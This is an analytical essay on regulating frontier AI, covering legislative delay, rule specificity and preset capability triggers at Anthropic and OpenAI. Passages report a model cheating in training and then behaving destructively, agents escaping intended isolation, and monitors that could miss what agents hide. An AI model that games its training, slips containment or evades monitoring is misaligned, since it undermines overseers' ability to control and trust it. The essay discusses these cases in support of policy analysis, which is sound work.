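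California's SB 53 appears to use "imminent" to mean that harm is about to happen. Developers normally have 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). If a developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended the bill to add a 24-hour deadline.

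The statute doesn't define "imminent", but a one-day deadline makes the most sense if someone has to respond to an emergency. The rule also applies only after a critical safety incident, so a developer that learned from a test that its model could help someone make a weapon would have no duty to tell anyone within 24 hours.

### How far AI moves while a law is made

A legislature needs time to act, and the models improve meanwhile. If a measured capability doubles every d months, and a law takes T months from the event that prompts it until it comes into force, the capability grows by a factor of

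2^(T/d)

If AI capability doubles every four months and a law takes 18 months to come into effect, capability doubles 4.5 times in that period, growing about 23-fold. For example, if models could complete tasks that take a person two hours when the legislature began, they could complete tasks that take about 45 hours when the law took effect.

Eighteen months is a realistic estimate of how long a new AI rule takes to come into force. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives SB 53's effective date as 1 January 2026, which was 15 months after the veto of SB 1047. Illinois passed its law faster, but its audit requirement starts about 17 months after the governor's signature. Congress can take several years. Amodei worried in June 2026 that even the first moves towards stronger rules were at least a year behind the technology.

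Estimates of the doubling time vary. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR measured the length of software tasks that models succeed at half the time. It put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, but 196 days since 2019. AISI's two estimates for cyber tasks, 8 and 4.7 months, differ almost as much. The table shows how much the result depends on the doubling time.

| Time needed to act | Growth if capability doubles every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 8 months |
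|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.6-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 6 months | 4-fold | 2.8-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 18 months | 64-fold | 23-fold | 5-fold |
| 3 years | 4,096-fold | 512-fold | 23-fold |

The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays constant. Progress could slow if developers ran short of computing power or money, or speed up if AI took over more of the research. The assumption is fairly safe over two months but very doubtful over three years, so the largest numbers in the table are unreliable as forecasts.

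Task length also doesn't measure danger, so a model that can work on a task 23 times as long is not 23 times as dangerous. The tasks may be harmless, safeguards may block harmful ones, and defenders can use the same models to repair their software. A model that succeeds half the time may be useless for an attack in which one mistake gives the attacker away. Software tasks don't measure how much a model can help with physical laboratory work. But danger can rise faster than task length. If a model fails only at the last step of an attack, a small improvement could make the whole attack possible.

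A legislature's evidence will be out of date by the time its rule takes effect. If lawmakers want a rule in force before models can complete 40-hour tasks, and the doubling time is four months, they have to begin about 18 months earlier, when models can complete tasks of about 1.8 hours. At that point the models may not look dangerous to most people.

The latest time to begin is therefore the expected date of the harm minus the time needed to act. Suppose a harm could begin in two years. A legislature that needs 18 months to act must start within six months, while an agency that can issue an order within a week can wait nearly two years.

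A legislature must act before harm is impending. It can wait for evidence of a present danger if it expects to still have enough time to act before the harm occurs, and it can learn more in the meantime. An emergency authority can wait until harm is impending if its order would still work then. But the legislature must have already created the authority and given it staff, access to the models and legal powers, because passing a law to do so during an emergency would take too long.

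One model is the Clean Air Act, which lets the Environmental Protection Agency order a polluter to stop when pollution presents an imminent and substantial endangerment. Congress lengthened the orders from 24 hours to 60 days and removed a condition that state or local authorities must first have failed to act. EPA (2021) says in its guidance that Congress meant the agency to use the power before anyone was hurt. When the agency wrote the guidance, it had used the expanded power against a specific source only three times. This suggests that a broad emergency power need not lead to constant intervention, although such rare use could also mean that the agency was too cautious.

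Whether an emergency order still works depends on how people get the model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off within minutes, so an authority could wait for signs of an attack. If the developer plans to publish the weights, or someone is likely to steal them, the authority has to act before that happens.

### Three hard cases

Suppose tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, but the police know of nobody who is trying. No harm is impending, but under the waste statute's approach there may be a present danger, because the model and the people who might misuse it both exist. EPA notes in its guidance on the Superfund law, which covers the cleanup of contaminated sites, that courts have found a danger imminent if the factors that create it are present, without requiring anyone to quantify the risk.

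The comparison is imperfect because, unlike chromium leaching into a river, a weapon requires someone to decide to make it. With enough users, though, the absence of a known attacker is only mildly reassuring. If each of 100 million users independently had a one-in-100-million chance of making a serious attempt in a given year, the chance that at least one would try would be about 63%. These numbers are invented, and most attempts might fail.

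It is harder to show that the model helps. The only large laboratory trial was inconclusive, so it resembles the smoke in the Maine case, and a proportionate response would be similar. A regulator could order the developer to pay for an independent trial and keep its safeguards running meanwhile. If the developer planned to publish the weights, the regulator would have good reason to delay publication until the trial ended, because it would have no further chance to prevent misuse once the weights were public.

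In another case, a developer is close to automating its own research. Automation harms nobody directly, so there is no impending harm. It probably doesn't count as a present danger either, since a court might dismiss a chain of events that runs through several future models as too speculative. The argument for early action is that a government that waited for a dangerous model to appear could have no time left to respond. If automation cut the doubling time for capability from four months to two, capability would grow 512-fold rather than 23-fold while a legislature spent 18 months on a law.

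The strength of that argument depends on the evidence that automation would have this effect. Anthropic's figures on Claude's share of its research are enough to justify requiring developers to measure and report how fast their research is moving, and setting up an authority that could intervene later. They don't justify a halt, because the claim that time to intervene is running out depends almost entirely on one company's measurements of itself.

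Other harms accumulate without any single incident. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over companies, governments and culture as they hand more and more decisions to AI systems. This could happen without any system rebelling, and the people involved might have good reasons to agree to each step. An incident-reporting law would probably miss this, because no single event would be serious enough to report.

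A rule that required an impending harm could never apply to such a case. A rule based on a closing window would not work much better, since there may be no identifiable last chance to act, and reversing course may just get steadily harder. A law can deal with slow harm, as the Honeywell case shows, but the residents there could measure the chromium in the soil, which averaged more than 30 times the state's limit. There is no agreed measure of how much control people have lost to AI, or agreed limit beyond which the loss is unacceptable. Lawmakers would have to develop both before they could write a binding rule, and they could start collecting the data now.

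### Imminence as a limit on state power

The best argument for strictly requiring imminence is that governments abuse vague threats. The 2002 American national security strategy called for adapting the concept of an imminent threat and acting even when the time and place of an attack were uncertain. The following year the United States invaded Iraq, largely because of weapons stockpiles that turned out not to exist. An official with a similarly open-ended power over AI could use it against a company that had displeased the president. Amodei himself wants any power to block models to include protections against political favouritism. Requiring officials to show that harm is about to occur makes a pretext harder to defend, because a court can ask what the harm is and when it is expected.

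Other limits can provide some of the same protection. A law can make an order expire after 60 days unless a judge renews it, and can require the regulator to publish its evidence. Webster's test was also meant for a much graver act than a product rule. Kearley argues that Webster was writing only about the use of force inside another country that had done nothing wrong, and that later writers mistakenly applied his words to all self-defence. It would be odd to require as strong a case for making a company test a model as for killing people on foreign soil. This reply is convincing for tests and audits, but weaker for a long halt to training, which could cost a great deal and which a government might be tempted to extend.

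Opponents of the imminence requirement say that it makes prevention impossible. A legislature that waits until there is "no moment for deliberation" can't legislate, because legislating requires deliberation. By then an irreversible harm may be unavoidable. Ordinary safety laws apply before danger is imminent. Cities require fire exits in buildings that are in no immediate danger of fire, and governments test medicines before anyone has been harmed.

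Defenders of the imminence requirement can reply that they want it only for emergency orders, which bypass the usual hearings and votes. That division is sensible, but it means that the lack of an imminent harm is no reason for a legislature to reject compulsory testing, and that Amodei's condition can apply to legislation only in one of its looser senses.

The looser senses can be abused as well. Almost any capable model "may present" some danger, and campaigners can say every year that this is the last chance to act. A legislature can guard against this by asking anyone who makes such claims when they expect the harm, how long the proposed rule would take to work and what would become impossible after the deadline. If the date passes and nothing they predicted has happened, lawmakers should trust their next deadline less.

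## How specific a threat must be for a rule to work

A rule can tell developers precisely what to do and still be useless. Frazier describes proposals in Utah and Washington on AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner. Companies would have to remind users at set intervals, sometimes every hour, that they are using an AI tool. Companies could easily comply, and inspectors could easily check. But it is unclear whether the reminders would do any good, and Frazier points out that users might start to ignore important notices too.

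### What a drafter has to know

To write a detailed rule, a drafter has to know who or what would cause the harm. Amodei thinks that people with the skill to make a biological weapon rarely want to kill large numbers of people, and that AI could give the skill to people who do. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to produce anthrax and Ebola in the 1990s and failed, even though one of its senior members had trained in virology. Amodei worries that a model without safeguards could soon guide someone with a science or engineering degree, but no biology degree, through the whole process. A regulator testing for that danger would know to recruit people with that background for a trial. If the danger came from a government laboratory instead, a trial with novices would reveal little about it.

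The drafter also needs to know how the model could lead to harm and where someone could intervene. If every path to the harm passes through the same point, the drafter only needs to know that point. Amodei's example of a good regulation is export controls on advanced chips, which he calls simple and thinks mostly work. Regulators can deny an authoritarian government the chips without predicting what it would do with a powerful model.

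A regulator then needs a way to tell whether a company has complied, and the company must be able to comply. A developer that has published a model's weights, for example, can't guarantee that a filter stays in place. A mistake about any of these things means the rule removes a smaller share of the risk, so by the threshold formula the legislature needs stronger evidence of danger to justify the rule.

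### Rules, standards and three types of regulation

In law, a rule is a precise command, such as a speed limit, and a standard is an open one, such as a duty to drive carefully. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes them by timing: lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court decides afterwards what a standard required. Rules usually cost more to create, but standards usually cost more to use, because each company has to work out what a court will expect and the court then has to judge what the company did. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to behave as the law intends under a rule, if they can find out at little cost what it requires.

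A rule is therefore worth its cost when it governs many similar decisions. Suppose, for illustration, that regulators spend $2 million working out a detailed rule, and that under a standard each decision costs a company an extra $100,000 in advice. The rule is cheaper after 20 decisions. If the technology changes so fast that regulators must redo their work every year, the rule has to govern 20 decisions a year to recover its cost. Companies that make DNA to order handle a steady stream of similar requests, which favours a rule. A standard is a better fit for frontier models, because only a few developers release them and each model differs from the last.

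Standards have a serious drawback when the harm is catastrophic, because the first court case may come after the catastrophe. Developers also know more than courts do about which precautions are cheap, but a standard gives them a reason not to share this knowledge, since a court might then expect everyone to take those precautions.

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies regulation by the stage of a company's work that it controls. Technology-based regulation prescribes equipment or steps. Performance-based regulation sets a required result and lets the company choose how to achieve it. Management-based regulation requires a company to study its own risks and plan how to control them, and often to carry out the plan.

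American meat inspection shows why a government might prefer the last of these. Inspectors traditionally looked at and smelled carcasses, which is a poor way to find microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture told meat and poultry plants to examine every stage of production, find the points where they could control a hazard, set a limit for each point and keep records. A plant does not need the department's approval for its plan, but inspectors can read it and the records and take their own samples.

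Coglianese and Lazer argue that performance-based regulation suits harms that the government can measure cheaply, and that technology-based regulation suits industries in which companies work in similar ways and methods change little. The case for management-based regulation is strongest when neither condition holds, as with frontier AI. California's SB 53 is management-based, since large developers write their own safety frameworks and face fines for breaking them. It is stricter than a Massachusetts law that requires companies to write plans for reducing their use of toxic chemicals but doesn't require them to follow or publish the plans.

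Management-based regulation depends on the company knowing more than the government about how to prevent the harm. A meat plant could draw on decades of research into which bacteria cause illness and what kills them. An AI developer knows more about its models than a legislature does, but it may not know what would make them dangerous. This kind of regulation also needs some description of the threat. The federal rules on chemical accidents, which followed the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, apply to companies that hold more than a set amount of listed substances. Instead of such a list, AI laws use the amount of training computation, which is a much rougher guide to danger.

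| Type | Example for AI | What the regulator must know | How it fails if the description of the threat is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology-based | Developers must run a filter that blocks weapons advice | The route to harm and a measure that blocks it | Developers install the measure, and the harm arrives by another route |
| Performance-based | A model may not raise a novice's chance of making a weapon above a set limit | Which result to prevent and how to measure it | Models pass the test while the real danger goes unmeasured |
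| Management-based | Developers must assess their risks, write a plan and follow it | The general aim, and how to tell a serious plan from an empty one | Developers prepare carefully for the wrong danger, or only produce paperwork |
| General standard | Developers must take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes | Only which harms to prevent; a court works out the rest later | Developers guess wrongly about what it requires, and the court corrects them after the harm |

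### Biological weapons and loss of control compared

Two measures against biological weapons interrupt a fairly well-known route to making them. The first is screening, in which companies that make synthetic DNA check orders for the sequences of dangerous pathogens. The second is a filter that stops an AI model from helping someone make a weapon. The table compares what someone drafting a rule knows about these measures with what they know about loss of control.

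| | Screening DNA orders | Filters against weapons help | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of the harm | A customer who wants a pathogen | A user who lacks the skill to make a weapon | The model, for reasons that are hard to predict |
| Route | The customer turns the DNA into a working pathogen | The model gives advice over weeks or months | Many are possible; cheating during tests is the best documented |
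| Where to interrupt it | Before the company ships the DNA | Before the user sees the answer | Where the model gets access to networks, passwords or computing power |
| Test of compliance | Disguised orders | Attempts to get past the filter | Inspection of the safeguards; no reliable test of the model |
| Who can comply | Companies that make DNA | Developers that run models on their own servers | Developers can confine a model, but can't guarantee its behaviour |

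Screening is the easiest of these to turn into a rule. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 providers fulfilled an order that contained the sequence of the 1918 flu virus. When he wrote in January 2026, no federal law required screening, and he supported making it compulsory. A regulator could check compliance as the study did, by placing disguised orders and counting how many providers fill them. Screening would also help against weapons made without AI, so its value does not depend on how much uplift models provide. But if the list of sequences omits a pathogen, a provider can follow the rule and still ship something dangerous.

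A rule about filters can easily target the wrong thing. Amodei is worried about a model giving interactive advice on obscure steps over weeks or months. He writes that people sometimes believe they have defeated Anthropic's filter because they got the model to print a virus's genome, but genomes are freely available. A rule against printing genomes would be precise and easy to test, but it would prevent almost nothing. A better rule would require that expert testers fail to find a method that defeats the filter across the whole subject.

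Nobody yet knows which advice matters most. The models in Hong and colleagues' trial were better at explaining cell growth than DNA assembly, but newer ones may have different strengths. A legislature that wrote a list of blocked topics into law now could easily choose the wrong ones, and a filter that blocked too much would obstruct ordinary biologists. It would therefore be wiser to set the result the filter must achieve and leave its design to developers.

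Loss of control is much harder to describe. Amodei says we don't need a specific story to see the danger, but he offers several to show how varied it could be. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in the science fiction it learned from. It might decide that humanity deserves to die for how it treats animals, or conclude that it is in a video game whose goal is to defeat everyone else. It might also develop something like a violent or paranoid personality. Removing science fiction from the training data would not address the other possibilities.

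A rule that seemed reasonable to many people could have made one known problem worse. When Claude behaved destructively after cheating in training, Anthropic solved the problem by permitting the cheating. If the law had already required developers to forbid cheating, it would have outlawed this solution.

So Amodei's specificity condition can't currently be met for a model's motives. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, may eventually help. Anthropic already uses it to look for signs of deception before releasing models, and in principle it could show what a model would do in situations nobody can safely test. But a regulator can't yet use it to pass or fail a model.

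The condition is easier to meet when a rule targets the means a model would need to do damage. Whatever its reasons, a model that does serious damage has to reach other systems before anyone stops it. As with chips, a drafter can write a rule that targets that step without knowing the other details of the threat. For example, AISI could tighten security after its own cyber tests went wrong without first finding out why the models had acted as they did.

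A containment rule could require developers to isolate agents during dangerous tests, give them only the access the task requires and keep a working way to shut them down. Inspectors could check all of this. The attack on Hugging Face shows that the risk is real, because OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents and failed. But containment is less useful once a developer sells the model, because customers pay for agents that can browse the web, write software and use company accounts. A more capable model may also find a way out that inspectors did not consider.

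A monitoring rule could require developers to keep records of what agents do and to respond to alarms within a fixed time. A regulator could test their response with staged alarms. People can't read everything that thousands of agents write, so developers need other models to do most of the monitoring. Amodei warns that AI systems across the industry may fail in the same way because they share training methods. A monitor built from the same base model as the agents could miss what the agents are hiding.

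Lawmakers can require incident reports without knowing much about a threat in advance, and those reports can supply the detail that later rules need if they cover near misses, which the state laws mostly leave out. Requiring a report every time an agent broke out of its intended limits would produce many trivial reports, so regulators would need staff to sort them.

A regulator could require AI developers to submit a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The regulator would not have to specify how the system might cause harm, because the developer would have to consider all the plausible ways. Britain adopted this approach for offshore oil and gas after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. An AI developer might argue that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, or that its safeguards would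 hold even if the model tried to defeat them.

But a safety case can become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. The official review found that its safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years was safe anyway. An AI regulator would need the power to reject a developer's safety case and experts who could find its flaws.

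By June 2026, Amodei was calling for binding rules on loss of control, even though he thought serious risks of this kind still lay ahead. He proposed compulsory outside tests for loss of control, cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated research. The government could then block a model that presented "unacceptable risks" in any of these areas. "Unacceptable" is a standard, so evaluators and officials would have to supply the detail that he had earlier expected legislators to wait for. This change is reasonable because they can revise a test much faster than Congress can amend a statute. It also lets a legislature act on loss of control before it knows how the harm would happen, provided it trusts the evaluators and officials to fill in the detail.

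### Anthropic's experience and the fight over SB 1047

The best argument for waiting until a threat is specific is that detailed rules written too early are often wrong. Amodei's main evidence is Anthropic's trouble with its own voluntary code. He asserts a figure of 95% for wasted compliance effort without saying which requirements wasted it or how anyone measured it. He also describes a threshold in the code that proved useful. When tests in 2025 suggested that models might be giving substantial help with biological weapons, the code led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections.

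Anthropic's experience therefore shows that some lines drawn early fail, but not how many. The general problem is credible because it also occurs in other industries. Coglianese and Lazer note that technology-based regulation can demand too much in some areas and too little in others, and can discourage companies from seeking better methods.

Amodei had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, and refers readers to two letters about it. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans and to be able to switch off models under their control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Early versions would also have created a Frontier Model Division, a new state body to issue guidance on safety.

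Hank Dempsey, Anthropic's head of state and local policy, sent the first letter to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks on 23 July, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reports. Anthropic offered its support if legislators replaced "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" with deterrence. Under this approach, companies would decide how to prevent a catastrophe, and the law would hold them responsible if they caused one. Anthropic argued that catastrophes were still hypothetical and the industry was still working out the best precautions.

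Deterrence through liability requires very little knowledge of the threat, because a court can examine how the harm happened afterward. But it works badly for the largest harms. A company that could pay at most $50 billion in damages has no financial reason to care about the other $450 billion of a $500 billion catastrophe. It might also discount a lawsuit that it thought unlikely, or expect to go bankrupt either way.

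Legislators accepted many of the changes, removing the new division and narrowing the state's power to act before any harm. Fortune (2024) reports that in August Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its possible harms to the industry, though he still worried about overly broad enforcement. The amended bill would let another state agency set binding requirements for auditors. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that Amodei thought this would probably work but wrote that the language had "enough ambiguity to raise concerns". The attorney general could also still ask a court to enforce the whole bill before any harm occurred, and Anthropic (2024) called this power "a vector for overreach".

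Anthropic complained in July that the bill was too prescriptive and in August that parts of it were too vague. Both complaints can be fair, because a detailed rule may prescribe the wrong precaution and a vague one leaves a company unable to tell whether it has complied. But no wording can avoid both problems while the threat remains unclear, so a legislature will not pass a bill if it waits for one that avoids both.

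Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) rejects the idea that the public must settle for a solution without an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and capabilities, apparently meaning a study of what models can do and how quickly they are changing. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports his objection that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. He also thought the bill might give the public false confidence because it covered only the largest and most expensive models.

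In the 30 days before the veto, Newsom signed 17 other bills on generative AI. Orrick's *California Gov. Newsom Vetoes Controversial Frontier AI Bill* (2024) lists laws on election deepfakes, sexually explicit deepfakes and copies of actors' likenesses among them. A drafter can specify who does what to whom in each of these cases, and victims already exist. A legislature that required the same specificity for every danger would mostly regulate harms that had already happened, which Newsom said he did not want.

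In reply to the governor's veto message, California State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, said that leading AI researchers had helped craft the bill and rejected any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis. He complained that the governor had faulted it both for going too far and for not going far enough, and added that voluntary commitments are unenforceable and rarely work out well for the public. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on thezvi, argued that the bill mainly required anyone who spent $100 million on a model to create, publish and follow safety protocols of their own choosing.

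Mowshowitz's description is an answer to much of Newsom's veto message, because the legislature needs far less evidence about where the technology is heading if developers write the protocols. Newsom's point about high-risk settings makes sense for software that screens job applicants, but it is weak for the dangers the bill addressed, since someone seeking help with a weapon would use an ordinary chatbot. He was right, though, that a model's cost is a poor guide to its danger.

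Besides requiring protocols, the final version of the bill imposed a duty to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. This part of the bill depended most on knowledge that nobody had, because neither courts nor developers had a settled idea of what reasonable care involved.

After the veto, Newsom's working group made its recommendations and Wiener wrote SB 53 to match them. Anthropic became the first large AI company to support it, according to KQED. SB 53 still had developers write and follow their own plans but left out the general duty of care. California therefore settled the argument by requiring less of developers, without first defining the threat more precisely.

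### Broad duties and arbitrary enforcement

Some people think it is a mistake to require a specific threat, because the most serious danger may be one that nobody has described. The US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury, even if no detailed rule covers them.

In 2010 a killer whale killed a trainer at SeaWorld in Florida. No regulation dealt with killer whales, but the government penalised SeaWorld for breaching its general duty as an employer, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2014. SeaWorld's own records of earlier incidents helped prove that the hazard was recognised. The same law also requires the government to show that the employer had a feasible way to reduce the hazard, which here meant barriers or distance between trainers and whales.

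The case supports broad duties, because someone drafting the law in 1970 was unlikely to have thought of whales. But the duty had no effect until somebody identified the hazard and the remedy, and by then a trainer had died. A proposal in the US Senate would create a similar duty for AI developers. That duty would work best alongside incident reports that turn unknown dangers into recognised ones, and would be least useful against a catastrophe without warning signs.

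Regulating companies instead of models is another way to cope with unknown risks. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argued for this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Developers change their models constantly. A law that covered only released models would also not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing. A regulator that supervised the whole company could look at security, testing and internal use together, much as bank regulators look at more than individual loans.

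Regulators of companies still need a way to choose which ones to cover. A revenue threshold is easy to apply, but it misses a small company with a dangerous model and includes a large one whose models are harmless. Frazier adds that start-ups dispute whether such thresholds spare them the cost of compliance. Supervising a whole company also gives officials more opportunities to interfere in matters unrelated to safety.

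Critics fear that officials will decide what broad duties mean as they go along. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, asked in his dissent in the SeaWorld case whether the government could use the same duty to forbid other dangerous entertainments, such as tackling in American football. In 2012 the Supreme Court set aside the broadcasting regulator's indecency findings against Fox and ABC because the networks lacked fair notice that a brief expletive or moment of nudity would break the rules. Frazier warns that "nebulous" safety standards can also favour large companies, which can better afford lawyers.

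A legislature can reduce these risks without describing the threat in detail. The regulator could publish guidance and protect any developer that had followed it in good faith. The law could also require the regulator to warn a developer and give written reasons before fining it. Amodei's proposal to limit the blocking power to four named dangers would prevent officials from using it as a general weapon, but they also couldn't use it against a fifth danger that the law had not named.

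How vague a rule can be depends on what the regulator can do to enforce it. If officials enforcing a duty to prevent serious harm can only demand an explanation or a further test, a mistake wastes some of the developer's time, whereas a mistaken order to withdraw a model can take away a large part of its business. The case for a broad duty is therefore good when the state asks developers to investigate and report, and much weaker when it wants to stop them from releasing a product.

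## Triggers set in advance

A trigger is an observable event or test result, named in advance, that sets off a stated response. Much of the fight over SB 1047 was about whether the evidence of danger was good enough yet. People who disagree about that might still agree on what evidence would be enough, and write down that standard before the evidence arrives.

### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gave the idea its best-known form. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer must delay release or even development until they are. Karnofsky had worked on the idea with METR in 2023, and Transformer also credits the AI researcher Paul Christiano and the UK government. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in January 2025, so he is not neutral about what followed, though he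 has been candid about it.

People can support triggers set in advance without agreeing about when the danger will come. Someone who expects dangerous models next year can expect the safeguards to take effect then, while people who think such models will never come can expect to pay for little more than some tests.

Karnofsky's main example is the danger that a model could stand in for the expert adviser a would-be weapon maker lacks. The measurable sign of this danger, which he calls a tripwire, is a model's ability to give such a person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggests that "substantial" could mean more than 10% for someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.

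This tripwire is precise on paper, but a true test would involve making the weapon, so evaluators mostly rely on written questions. A model that fails them is probably far from the tripwire, but passing them is only weak evidence that a model has reached it.

The trigger also needs a safety margin. Suppose capability doubles every four months, the developer tests every three months, and safeguards take six months to build. Up to nine months can then pass between the last test below the trigger and the completion of the safeguards, and in that time capability grows by 2^(9/4), or about 4.8-fold. The trigger therefore has to be set at about a fifth of the dangerous level. A wider margin is safer but makes developers build safeguards for more models that turn out to be harmless.

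In the example, the developer may release the model only in a form that reliably prevents a determined person from getting the advice, and must store the weights where terrorists are very unlikely to steal them. A developer that can't meet both conditions should not release or even keep the model.

The last part is a judge, a role the companies filled themselves in 2024. Karnofsky expected outside auditors to follow, and then regulation, perhaps in about two years. He also allowed for an escape clause that would let a developer drop its commitments if a careless rival was close to overtaking it.

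At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set limits beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. Karnofsky proposed six capabilities as candidate triggers in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024). By early 2026, 12 companies had published safety frameworks of this general kind, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

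### Anthropic's biological threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. ASL-3 was meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons, and to make the model's weights harder to steal. In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 and released the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

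Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, although it had not established this, as TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reports. Anthropic (2026) later wrote that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high. More than nine months after the decision, and after a well-funded trial, the company still lacked compelling evidence of high risk, according to Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

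Anthropic alone judged whether its trigger had been met, but it did follow through with the response. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had started work before it needed to, in anticipation of models stronger than Claude Sonnet 3.7. It added classifiers and restricted outbound network traffic. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without something like the policy, because the work required cooperation from many departments with other priorities.

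Anthropic revised its safety policy on 14 May, about a week before it activated ASL-3, and narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that the company had weakened the requirement at the last minute. Anthropic had also promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but had not publicly done so. When a journalist asked about this, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated", according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

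Still, Anthropic acted out of doubt, without proof of danger. That was reasonable because the safeguards were affordable. A legislature could ask every developer to do the same without first establishing how dangerous the models are.

### The end of Anthropic's pause pledge

The old policy also implied that Anthropic would stop training or releasing models if it could not make them safe enough. Version 3.0 dropped this in February 2026. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

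Anthropic expected the next levels to require defences that no company could build alone. RAND, a research institute, had said that protecting model weights against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, says Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Keeping the pledge could then have required Anthropic to pause for years while rivals continued.

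He adds that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the dangerous capabilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but the problem is general. A company's interpretation of a test is less trustworthy when the result could require a very expensive response that the company itself would pay for.

In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report. The reports also cover some unreleased models. Anthropic keeps its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do, but it now presents stronger measures as recommendations for the whole industry.

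Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund disliked the change at first and then warmed to it. They had doubted from the beginning that Anthropic would pause, and its policy had always contained an escape clause. They prefer an honest policy to a promise that nobody expects the company to keep. But they worry that other companies will weaken their own pledges without adding reports, and that admitting unacceptable danger in a Risk Report would cause much less alarm than a pause. Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments.

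Anthropic withdrew the pledge before it applied, so nobody learned whether the company would have kept it. Williams and Freund point out that if competition is the obstacle, Anthropic ought to be pressing for regulation. Amodei's call for binding rules four months later was at least consistent with that.

### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. Under the 2025 version, a High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. For cyberattacks, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

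On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra. It paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra was the first OpenAI model to cross the threshold. OpenAI released Astra two days later.

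This trigger was clearer than Anthropic's because a tester can watch a model break into a browser, but nobody can watch it help make a real weapon. The words "many" and "well-protected" still leave some room for argument. OpenAI went from doubt to a firm answer in 25 days. The company was unlikely to have been exaggerating, since Astra broke into a hardened network in AISI's later tests.

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders decide.

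OpenAI responded by delaying parts of Astra's development, giving its most advanced cyber abilities to only a small group of testers at first, and adding monitoring that can halt a task. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the monitoring could also interrupt legitimate work.

It is much harder to tell whether the response was enough. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. That estimate includes only the model's own refusals. OpenAI also uses classifiers and watches suspicious accounts, so the real chance should be lower, but the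 company did not state how much risk remained or how much it would accept.

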